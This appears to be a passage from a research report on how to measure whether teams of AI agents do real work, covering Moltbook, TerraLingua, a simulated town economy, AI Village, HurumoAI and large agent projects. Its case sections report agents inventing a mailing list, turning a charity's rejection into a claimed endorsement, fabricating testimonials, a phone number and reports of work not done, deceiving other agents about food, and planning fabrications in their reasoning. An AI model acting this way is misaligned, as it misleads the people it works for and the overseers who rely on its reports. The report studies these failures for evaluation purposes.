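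In the worked example, an agent had to write a machine-learning research paper. The agent and the 79 helpers it launched generated about 13 million tokens. The timeline shows a long stretch of setting up permissions and tools at the start, and repeated cycles of writing and reviewing the manuscript at the end. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens that the analysis assigned to activities, while thinking of solutions took about 22,000, less than 0.2%. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

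Condensing the run lost some of the evidence needed to decide whether the team polished a paper instead of doing research. Each output received one main label, so an idea in the middle of a message about debugging would not be counted. The helpers did 89% of the work, measured in tokens, and their labels describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. The large amount of self-review might also be worthwhile, but judging that would require comparing the drafts before and after each review.

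The tool can help a reader find the right drafts. It recorded 922 cases in which one agent opened a file that another had written. In one, a helper was told to fix nine problems listed in a review of the manuscript, and it opened the review. This shows that the helper had access to the criticism, but a reader would have to check the next version of the manuscript to see whether it fixed anything.

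Pilditch and colleagues had the same model label each of the main agent's outputs five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but a model that misunderstands a category can make the same mistake five times. Showing that the labels are correct would require comparing them with labels that experts assigned independently.

### Why a run failed and whether the work was done

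Reading transcripts is most useful when it produces an explanation that someone can test. Huang and colleagues tested theirs by replacing each faulty step their judge had found with a correction and letting the team of agents continue. For comparison, they also continued from the same point without a correction. In four of seven setups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs, and in the other three it made no clear difference. This suggests that the judge had often found a place where a better step would have changed the result. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while weaker models ran the agents. On a multiple-choice question, a correction from a stronger model may nearly give away the answer. Having Gemini rewrite steps without errors would show how much of the gain came from its help alone.

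Reading transcripts is a much less reliable way to tell whether agents finished the job. Confident closing messages misled the judges that Advani tested, and some of the evidence may not be in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues note that their scanners can't detect faults in a scoring program that the transcript doesn't show.

The research paper in Pilditch and colleagues' example had 46 references, which the researchers looked up in three public catalogues of publications. They verified 20 and found matching titles for another 8, but could not confirm the remaining 18. For a paper that human researchers had written on the same problem, only 4 of 69 references remained unconfirmed. The owner can use missing catalogue entries to decide which references to look up, however thorough the citation work appears in the transcript, but a missing entry doesn't prove that an agent invented the source.

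## Large agent societies and the measurement of their activity

Most tests of whether a conversation achieved anything rely on a standard from outside the conversation. A simulated society or a forum for agents usually has no such standard, because nobody has given the agents a job with a result to check.

Early simulations, such as the virtual town in *Generative Agents*, were designed to produce believable behaviour. According to *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), most studies of this kind run for at most a couple of simulated weeks and report only that agents act in recognisably human ways. Believability is a poor test of work, since busywork can also be believable. More recent studies measure the text that agents produce, or change something in the society and look for effects elsewhere.

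### A forum for agents

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment, reply to comments and vote. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which uses posts and comments collected up to 9 March, found about 120,000 active agents, less than 5% of the total registered by 12 February.

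How agents join Moltbook explains much of what they do there. A person installs Moltbook as an add-on to OpenClaw, an agent program. The program regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, and the agent works through it by looking at recent posts and perhaps commenting on one or writing its own. From 5 February, the checklist called for a check-in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent may therefore comment because the next step mentions commenting, even if it has nothing to add.

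### Measuring new words and relevance

Shekkizhar and Earle analysed 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments from Moltbook's first three weeks. One of their measures is the share of a comment's words that no earlier comment under the same post has used:

new-word share = (different words not used in earlier comments) / (different words in the comment).

Suppose the first two comments are "The tax table looks wrong" and "Check the tax table". A third agent writes "The discount code looks wrong". Two of the five words in this comment, "discount" and "code", are new, so the comment scores 2 / 5 = 40%.

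Another measure tests whether a comment belongs under its post. After removing common words such as "the" and "with", it divides the number of words that the comment *c* and the post *p* share by the number of different words in the two together. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity, *J*(*c*, *p*). The measure then subtracts the comment's average similarity to ten randomly chosen posts:

specificity = *J*(*c*, *p*) − average *J*(*c*, random post).

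The post "Invoices with discounts show wrong totals" and the comment "Wrong totals? Check rounding" share two of their seven different content words, so *J* is 2 / 7, or about 0.29. If one of the ten random posts has five content words and shares only "check" with the comment, its similarity to the comment is 1 / 8. If the other nine share nothing with the comment, the average is 0.0125, and subtracting it from *J* gives a specificity of about 0.27. The subtraction corrects for words that would fit anywhere, much as comparison with a placebo message corrects for effects that any message would have.

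### Varied comments with little to do with the post

Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% wrote comments that differed greatly from one another. Someone who followed a single agent might therefore think it was responding to what it read, and would notice the problem only by comparing its comments with the posts.

In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. This includes the 56% that shared no content words with it at all. The other 9% presumably shared some words, but no more than with random posts. Shekkizhar and Earle also used a neural network to compare meanings, in case agents were discussing the same subject in different words. That was true of 29% of the comments with no shared content words. The other 71%, about 40% of the whole sample, looked generic by both measures.

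Later comments also added fewer and fewer new words. The table gives averages over 20,000 posts that had at least five comments.

| Position of comment | New words | New pairs of adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82% | 92% |
| 5th | 63% | 84% |
| 10th | 45% | 69% |
| 15th | 32% | 54% |
| 20th | 21% | 37% |
| 30th | 10% | 18% |

Some decline is inevitable, because common words appear early in any discussion. Without the same figures for a human forum, the table can't show that agents repeat one another more than people do. The last row also describes an unusual minority of posts, since 95% have 24 comments or fewer. Long threads may contain a lot of repetition by one agent. When an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once about a fifth of the time, and one agent left 1,002 comments on a single post.

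Only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. These replies were more relevant to the text they answered, and 27% shared no content words with it, compared with 56% of comments on posts. This may be because a direct reply gives an agent something specific to respond to, or because better-built agents use the reply function more.

### What the word measures miss

The share of new words in a comment is an unreliable measure of whether it adds new ideas. If three agents have blamed the tax table and a fourth writes "The tax table isn't wrong", the fourth makes the most useful point in the thread but adds only one new word. An irrelevant poem about the sea would score close to 100%. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of relevance, and even a relevant comment in new words may be false.

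Short comments score low on specificity partly because of how the score is calculated. A four-word comment taken entirely from a post with 100 different content words has a similarity of only 0.04. A short comment is also more likely to share no words with its post, even when it is a sensible response such as "Who pays for this?" The median comment was 22 tokens long before common words were removed, and specificity rose steadily with length. Some of that rise comes from the calculation, though some may also reflect more careful comments.

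Shekkizhar and Earle checked their measures by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 2,000 comments into six categories. Claude labelled 43% of the high-specificity comments as substantive, compared with only about 3% of the others, judging by the overall figures, so the specificity measure is useful as a rough filter. Claude also labelled 28% of all the comments as spam, but this isn't an estimate for Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers chose fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative specificity.

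On 200 of these comments, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet assigned the same category 66.5% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.557, which is only moderate agreement. Both models come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes, so labels from human readers would have been a stronger check.

It is also unclear how much of the text came from agents acting on their own. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that an unsecured database let people pose as agents. People had staged some of the most widely shared posts, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language. Other accounts may have been simple scripts. The busiest persistent account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data acted 58,995 times, typically 0.012 seconds apart, far too fast for a language model to read a post and write a reply.

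Moltbook's agents had no common task, which is the largest limitation for anyone running a team. Two agents repairing a billing program have a shared goal and test results to react to, so the 65% figure can't be used to estimate how much of their conversation is relevant.

### Replies, relationships and checklists

Other studies of Moltbook look at who answers whom, which avoids the problems of counting words. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cover 40 days.

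| | Holtz | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 13,875 | 1,312,238 |
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median wait for the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Links between agents that run both ways | 19.7% | 3.3% |

In the last row, two agents are linked if one has responded to the other, and the link runs both ways if each has responded to the other. The figure for human platforms is 22% to 60% in the studies that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The fall from 19.7% to 3.3% suggests that agents formed even fewer relationships as the forum grew. But missing data may explain some of the fall, because Zerhoudi and colleagues collected complete threads for only 7,243 busy posts and may have missed replies elsewhere.

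Both studies found very little conversation. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates, some of them advertising cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of messages. In the longer study, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. A classifier trained on human arguments found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. It labelled only 0.01% as disagreements, a rate so low that the classifier may not recognise how agents disagree.

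*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. It finds many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few agents producing much of the activity and interest in a post fading over time. These patterns can arise without conversation. If every agent commented on whichever post was at the top of the page without reading it, a few posts would still collect most of the comments. Holtz makes the same point about the short chains of contacts that connect most agents on Moltbook, since such chains also occur in networks that aren't social.

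Zerhoudi and colleagues' most useful evidence concerns the checklists. They used archived copies to identify six changes to Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each one. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a new checklist included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. If one sentence of instructions can cause such a drop, the number of posts is a poor measure of how much the agents had to discuss.

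The 48% fall may overstate the effect of that sentence. Posts had more than doubled after another change on 25 February, so the fall could partly be the end of a surge. Agents also didn't follow everything in the new checklist. Its top priority was responding to activity on their own posts, yet the share of threads in which the author took part barely moved, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Only four days of data were available after the checklist change.

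In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders (Associated Press, 2026). Meta said the purchase would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October, covers about three times as many posts as the dataset that ended on 9 March, which suggests that agents kept posting after the sale.

### Notes that outlive their authors

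A stronger test of whether agents' output matters is whether other agents use it. *TerraLingua* was built to apply this test. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts up to 3,000 steps. Agents need food to survive and can produce offspring. They die after at most 100 steps, so knowledge can reach later generations only through written notes, messages or the agents that heard them.

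A Claude model examined what each author could see and remember when writing a note, and marked the earlier notes that the author had reused, changed or referred to. In the standard version of the world, the longest chain of linked notes in each run averaged 175 notes. When agents could write notes but not read them afterwards, the chains stayed short. This is expected if the links reflect real reuse, although the model's input also showed that those authors had no notes in view.

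Some notes were clearly useful. One agent left markers along a path, and others later used them to find their way and gather food. But reusing notes can also spread falsehoods or create more paperwork. One agent falsely warned that food was scarce in the south so that others would leave the area to it. Another note, a "collaboration wiki", consisted largely of instructions for contributing to the wiki and a list of agents that had improved other collaboration documents.

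The survival figures are a useful check because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the notes. Each row is an average of five runs.

| Version of the world | Notes per agent | Steps the population survived |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Agents encouraged to be creative | 9.62 | 108 |
| No suggestions about what to do | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| Notes unreadable after writing | 3.29 | 2,251 |
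| Plentiful food and a longer record of past steps | 3.70 | 419 |

The agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most notes but died out first because they neglected to gather food and reproduce. Anyone who measured productivity by counting notes would have ranked this population highest.

The populations that couldn't read notes lasted longest. *TerraLingua* suggests that having less information to process at each step may have improved their decisions. The notes in the standard world may still have contained useful information, and a placebo test with notes from an unrelated run could help show whether they did. Without that comparison, the notes' long family trees show that notes influenced other notes, but not that they helped the population survive.

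Novelty was also a poor guide to reuse. An LLM judge rated about 1.6% of the notes in the world with plentiful food as moderately or highly novel, four times the share in the standard world. Yet agents there built less on earlier notes. The longest line of descent averaged only 102 notes, although those populations also had less time to extend it.

### Following money through a simulated town

Regmi and colleagues (September 2026) studied a simulated economy that records every payment. A hundred agents live in a copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal. They work shifts and buy food, and some run businesses and set prices. Money enters and leaves only through recorded accounts, so the researchers can change one thing and see how far the effect spreads without reading any conversations.

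The main comparison was between runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many. A standard economic model predicts that extra demand will raise prices and wages. The table shows the results over two simulated weeks, with amounts in Nepalese rupees. The third row is the difference between the first two.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
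| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.94 |
| Revenue from other sources | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold while wages and prices hardly changed. Regmi and colleagues divide the rise into 1.5 times as many active businesses and about 3.07 times as much revenue for each. But the third row shows that almost all of the increase came from the tourists' spending, which the experimenters controlled. The businesses kept the extra money, and the agents bought about as much from them as before.

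These figures compare separate runs with steadily low or steadily high numbers of tourists, so they show how a busy town differs from a quiet one, although the paper calls this a demand shock. The researchers also ran versions with a sudden, temporary rush of tourists, which would test more directly how agents react to change.

The town's design may also have kept prices flat. Menus started with fixed prices, and agents used the price-changing tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls per run. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they could raise wages when business was good, but they haven't tested this. If a reminder were enough, the problem would be the instructions rather than the agents' ability to run a business.

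A second experiment gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents and nothing to the other 80 in the same town. This comparison is cleaner because both groups faced the same prices and events. After 311 simulated hours (about 13 days), the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the grant, and this difference could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, but the agents had only a short time to spend theirs.

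How long a society is observed also affects how much it seems to change. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth correlated at 0.964 with the starting order, so the town seemed almost unchanged. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26 weeks, though only one run lasted 26 weeks.

Agents in the town used their memory tools 1,369 times per run on average. When the researchers removed those tools, they detected no change in any economic outcome. The memory calls may therefore have been busywork, but with only six pairs of runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

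The clearest waste was in the agents' attempts to start conversations. Inviting another agent to a conversation was their second most common action, but with the main model 97% of invitations failed, mostly because the town limited how many conversations an agent could be in. In one run, agents received a plain-language error message explaining the limit 3,894 times, yet they showed no measurable shift to other actions. The designers chose the limit, so the failures don't show that agents are bad at conversation. But a count of tool calls would make socialising look like one of the town's main activities, even though very few invitations succeeded.

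## Case reports from long-running agent teams

A case report follows one team of agents through one job, so it can explain how that team wasted a week or got something done, which statistics about thousands of agents can't. To use the report as evidence, a reader needs to know what the agents said, what they had produced when they stopped, and how anyone found this out.

Many of the best-documented cases come from the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich described it as an outside observer, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent keeps a memory file and decides what to add to it after every 40 actions. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Most of the case reports come from the organisers, but anyone can check them against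 the agents' chat, memories and reasoning on the Village's website.

### A scavenger hunt on paper

The organisers once offered the agents a way to ask people to do physical tasks, and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt, which was more feasible. Over the next five minutes the agents added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule covering 24 time zones. They called one another's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived", and named the project the Global Data Mosaic. OpenAI's o3 started on a flowchart for handling the data that participants would send in, but the project had no participants and collapsed.

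Kozobarich points out that every step made sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, someone has to track them, and a dashboard would help with that. An LLM judge that rated the messages one at a time might therefore approve nearly all of them. None of the steps tested whether the agents could get even one person to take part.

The case is better evidence of how a plan grows than of serious waste, because the organisers had asked for a brainstorm and it took only five minutes. The agents lost much more time to their next large mistake.

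### The contact list that never existed

For their second goal, the Village agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 took on the search for a venue and invented a budget, a phone and eventually a 93-person mailing list. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", which may have made the list seem more real. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while people in the chat repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village's help desk.

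Tekofsky, of AI Digest, estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the four agents each lost more than eight hours, or at least 32 hours in total. Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement for spreading the false belief. The agents could have settled the matter by opening the file and asking o3 where the names had come from.

Agents can mistake a long search for evidence that the thing they are looking for exists. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a nonexistent document and then treated people's corrections as gaslighting. The agents took the logs of their own searches and discussions as support for the document's existence.

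The event still took place. The agents sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, and by day 20 the organisers had asked them to stop looking and pick a park. Sonnet advertised the event on Twitter and found a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, to host it. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, heard the story and voted on how it should continue.

During the event, Opus tried to order cheese pizza for the guests, and a few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived. They came from a nearby running group that had some left over and happened to offer them. The transcript and the pizzas together would still convince most readers that the order had worked. To find out that the agent hadn't supplied the pizza, someone had to ask where it came from, not just check that it was there.

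### Records nobody reread

The Village agents write a lot for one another. Kozobarich found onboarding guides that nobody showed to new agents, and documents recording lessons that the agents later had to relearn. Giving the agents a tool to search the Village's history didn't solve the problem.

Adam Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, described an early version of this habit in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. The agents wrote Google Docs and tried to share them, when they could have posted the same text in the group chat. Binksmith told them this was inefficient. The agents agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the others couldn't open them. Binksmith suspects that the agents were imitating human professionals and favoured Google Docs because their instructions mentioned their Google accounts.

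Kozobarich doesn't count the documents or how often agents opened them, so "nobody reread them" is an observer's impression. Researchers could check it against file logs, much as *TerraLingua* traced which notes later authors reused. But an agent can open a record without using it. In *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), Tekofsky describes how GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, and calls this "a new type of busy work".

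### How a rejection became an endorsement

In autumn 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that one charity, Heifer International, sent separate, explicit rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

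Opus understood Heifer International's reply, but Sonnet reasoned that because Heifer had "politely declined", it must have read and reviewed the tool. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. After dozens of emails, Opus was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign, agents were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

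The organisers could work all this out because they had the two replies, the outgoing emails, the memory files and the agents' written reasoning. Opus's memory contained both its own rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and nothing in it reconciled the two. Someone who read only the later emails would have had no reason to suspect that the endorsement was originally a refusal.

The Claude agents also exaggerated when no colleague had given them a false claim to build on. In a second batch of emails, they promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Most were accurate at first and started inventing things after about five to ten emails. Opus claimed that many teachers already used the game, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Sharing a false claim may still have sped up the exaggeration in the Heifer case.

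Across the two campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Counting emails sent would have overestimated the outreach roughly tenfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all accurate. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

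### What the Village achieved

The agents also achieved real results, some of which outside records confirm. Their final appeal for their first fundraiser, *🚨 Last Chance to Make a Difference! 🚨*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for one charity and $503 from nine for another, with links to the donation pages.

| Goal | Result | What to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, 2025 | About $2,000 | People in the chat helped, and most donors were following the project |
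| Hold an event for 100 people | 23 attended | A volunteer hosted it |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | The organisers closed the chat to people midway |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants | The design had no control condition |
| Start blogs | 98 subscribers to the most popular one | Viewers of the Village were often the audience |
| Raise money for charity, 2026 | $510 | People could no longer join the chat |

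The two fundraisers show why even the amount of money raised can be a poor measure of agents' work. The 2026 agents were more capable and built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, yet they raised about a quarter as much. Their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, by @claude.opus.46.model, showed $505 towards a goal of $5,000. Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were following the project, and followers had been the main source of donations.

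But the agents also misdirected much of their effort. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents also worried that donors wouldn't trust them, and Kozobarich reports that they put more effort into ways to verify the campaign than into reaching donors. Some of this was unavoidable, because the agents had rules against contacting strangers.

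The organisers gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. This is some evidence that the agents didn't need one another for those goals, but the comparison is rough because Tekofsky doesn't give the number of trials or the scores.

By contrast, messages helped agents in a contest to win as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. A message such as "I'm winning at this one" was useful because it gave its readers the result of a game they hadn't tried. Such messages also undermined the contest's purpose, which was to compare the agents.

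### A constitution and a company

Andy Hall, a political scientist, asked agents to write a constitution and then use it to produce policy recommendations. In Kozobarich's account, the constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000 and became "illegible" and "unwieldy". The agents had incentives to make substantive policy but spent more time debating procedure. They warned one another against spending too much time on procedure, then kept adding more of it.

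A long constitution can be useful, since rules can prevent later disputes. The stronger evidence of busywork is that the agents spent time meant for policies on the rules. Kozobarich doesn't say how many policies the agents produced, or whether a team with a fixed 200-word constitution produced better ones. But the case shows that an agent can describe a problem accurately without changing its behaviour, so a warning about wasted effort in a transcript is no evidence that the waste stopped.

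The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company, HurumoAI, in June 2025 and staffed it with five AI agents, two of them co-founders. The agents could email, chat, make phone calls and appear on video. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff recalls that agents would phone him unprompted to report a day's work they had not done. He estimates that about 10% of what they told him was "completely made-up". When a human intern joined, the agents had trouble supervising her because they forgot what they had asked her to do.

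The company did produce a website, Sloth Surf, which lets people who are about to waste time on videos send an agent to watch them and email back a summary. After almost a year it had what Ratliff calls "a decent number of users", but no investment. Kyle, the agent acting as chief executive, gained more than 300 connections on LinkedIn with posts about start-up life, two of which opened with opposite claims about whether hiring is easy or hard.

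Ratliff's 10% is an offhand estimate, and it is unclear from the interview how much of the website he built or repaired himself. But the same team produced both the false reports and the working product, so a manager who caught one invented report and assumed everything else was made up too would have been wrong about the product.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive product of an agent team so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to speed up without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents proved that they do, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

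OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms the widely repeated figures. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the group that found it had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Some reports give almost five million messages, but that figure covers all the problems OpenAI tried.

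We can tell that the agents did real work without judging those messages, because GPT-6 Astra spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. That is a far smaller task than checking the proof by hand.

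It is much less clear how much the messages contributed. The totals work out to one message for every 48,000 tokens of output. If the average message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of what the agents wrote. That would suggest the agents spent most of their effort working alone, but the messages could still have been important, because one sentence can change the direction of months of mathematical work.

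OpenAI describes several other things that could have made the difference:

- The agents ran on a new internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version during the work.
- Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.
- Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. The winning group received such guidance.
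- The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their sessions with those tools and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

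The Codex summaries and the earlier solution are good reasons to think that sharing results helped. They gave agents useful mathematics that other agents had found. In theory, a proven step is a good thing to share because it is hard to find and comparatively easy to check. But people chose what to pass on, so this isn't evidence about the 2.7 million messages that agents sent within their groups.

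Testing those would require another run with the same model, budget and starting material, in which agents couldn't message one another. Independent attempts would be a strong baseline here, because one correct proof is enough and agents don't need a vote to recognise it. OpenAI's account includes no such run, and Anthropic's forum of 45 agents also lacked one. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing bill at several million dollars, so a repeat without messaging may not happen soon.

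### Large programs and a small app

Software projects offer more examples of teams that clearly produced something. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys long, realistic tasks that researchers study by reading a few runs closely instead of averaging many. In one, a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile Linux, one of the largest programs in wide use. In another, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with a million lines of code.

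Compiling Linux is a demanding test, and agents can't pass it just by claiming success. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues consider these projects stronger evidence that agents can work productively for a long time than that the resulting software is good enough for everyday use. Public bug reports document problems in both programs. Admirers and critics of the compiler disagreed without disputing any facts, because admirers compared it with what earlier agents could do and critics compared it with what an expert would write.

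The survey also found that almost every published case left out something a reader would need, such as a clear statement of what it tested, a record of when people stepped in, public logs or the cost. Often the only account came from the people who ran the experiment.

Kapoor and colleagues tried to do better with their own trial, in which they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

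The agent succeeded, but the logs show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Nobody could have learned this from the app itself. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing, which a user can discover with one tap. Apple's reviewers either missed it or accepted it.

Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had decided yet. The agent had to do some checking in case Apple objected and it needed to respond, but most checks could only confirm that nothing had happened. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its memory files. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3, although a simple timer would have cost even less.

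### A mistaken verdict of busywork

In *Field Notes from the AI Frontier*, the developer of Rappterbook, a hobby project in which 99 agents post and comment on a social network, recounts asking the agents to write one Python file that would connect eight existing parts of a simulated Mars base. The instructions specified the format and called for code instead of conversation. The agents responded with 134 discussions, one with 84 comments. A program that collected finished code from the posts found none, and the developer called the result "theater".

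Five agents had posted working Python, but the count was zero because the collecting program looked only for code blocks whose opening label gave both the language and a file name. These agents had given only the language.

The team may still have failed. The developer doesn't report whether any of the five pieces of code would have connected the parts of the simulation, and the agents had ignored an explicit instruction about labels. Most of the discussions may well have been busywork. But a small change to the instructions or the collecting program can fix a labelling error, whereas a team that can't write code needs a different model or design.

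The project's other counters were also unreliable. The activity log was missing about three quarters of the comments, and the statistics showed no votes although agents had cast 294. Another program showed full agreement on a new task before the agents had discussed it, because it was counting agreements from the previous task.

A simple test would have exposed the missing code. Before trusting a count of zero, the developer could have posted a working file the way an agent might and checked whether the program found it. Reading a few of the posts that scored zero would probably have worked too.

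### Why striking cases are a poor guide to frequency

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The contact list case shows that four agents can search for days for a file that people have told them doesn't exist, and the Heifer emails show how a refusal can turn into an endorsement in a few steps. Both cases also suggest experiments. For example, a researcher could restart the Heifer campaign with Sonnet's claim removed from the agents' memories and count how many false endorsements still appeared.

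Case reports can't show how common a pattern is, because people choose which cases to report. Suppose two teams each run 1,000 sessions, and one invents a fact in 1% of them while the other does so in 30%. If observers publish the three strangest stories from each team, readers won't be able to tell which team invents facts more often.

The direction of the bias depends on who reports the case. Ratliff was making a podcast, and an agent that phones to describe imaginary work is better material than one that fixes a web page. Companies, in contrast, have an incentive to emphasize successes. OpenAI started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and several other problems, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising. Its announcement mainly covers the successes, so it gives little idea of what such a team achieves on a typical hard problem.

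Several stories can also share one cause. The Village runs a single copy of each model, and that copy's memory carries over from one goal to the next. After Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded many supposed software faults, it came to expect them and attributed its next misclick to another one. Ten such episodes from one agent are closer to one observation of the model than to ten. The sources also overlap, because Hall and Tekofsky co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as "existence proofs" and warns that another run might have gone quite differently.

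Reading for memorable cases can also miss things. When Tekofsky wrote about the Heifer emails, the organisers hadn't noticed any case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. They later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 in which an agent planned to fabricate something and did so. Unlike individual stories, the search gives a rate, about one in 1,700 summaries. That rate covers only intentions the agents wrote down, so it leaves out the far more common false claims made without any sign of intent.

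An owner who wants case reports to show how a team ordinarily performs can choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. For example, the owner could draw twenty of last month's jobs at random and write up every one, including the dull ones. This would give a much fairer picture of the team, though it would produce fewer good anecdotes.
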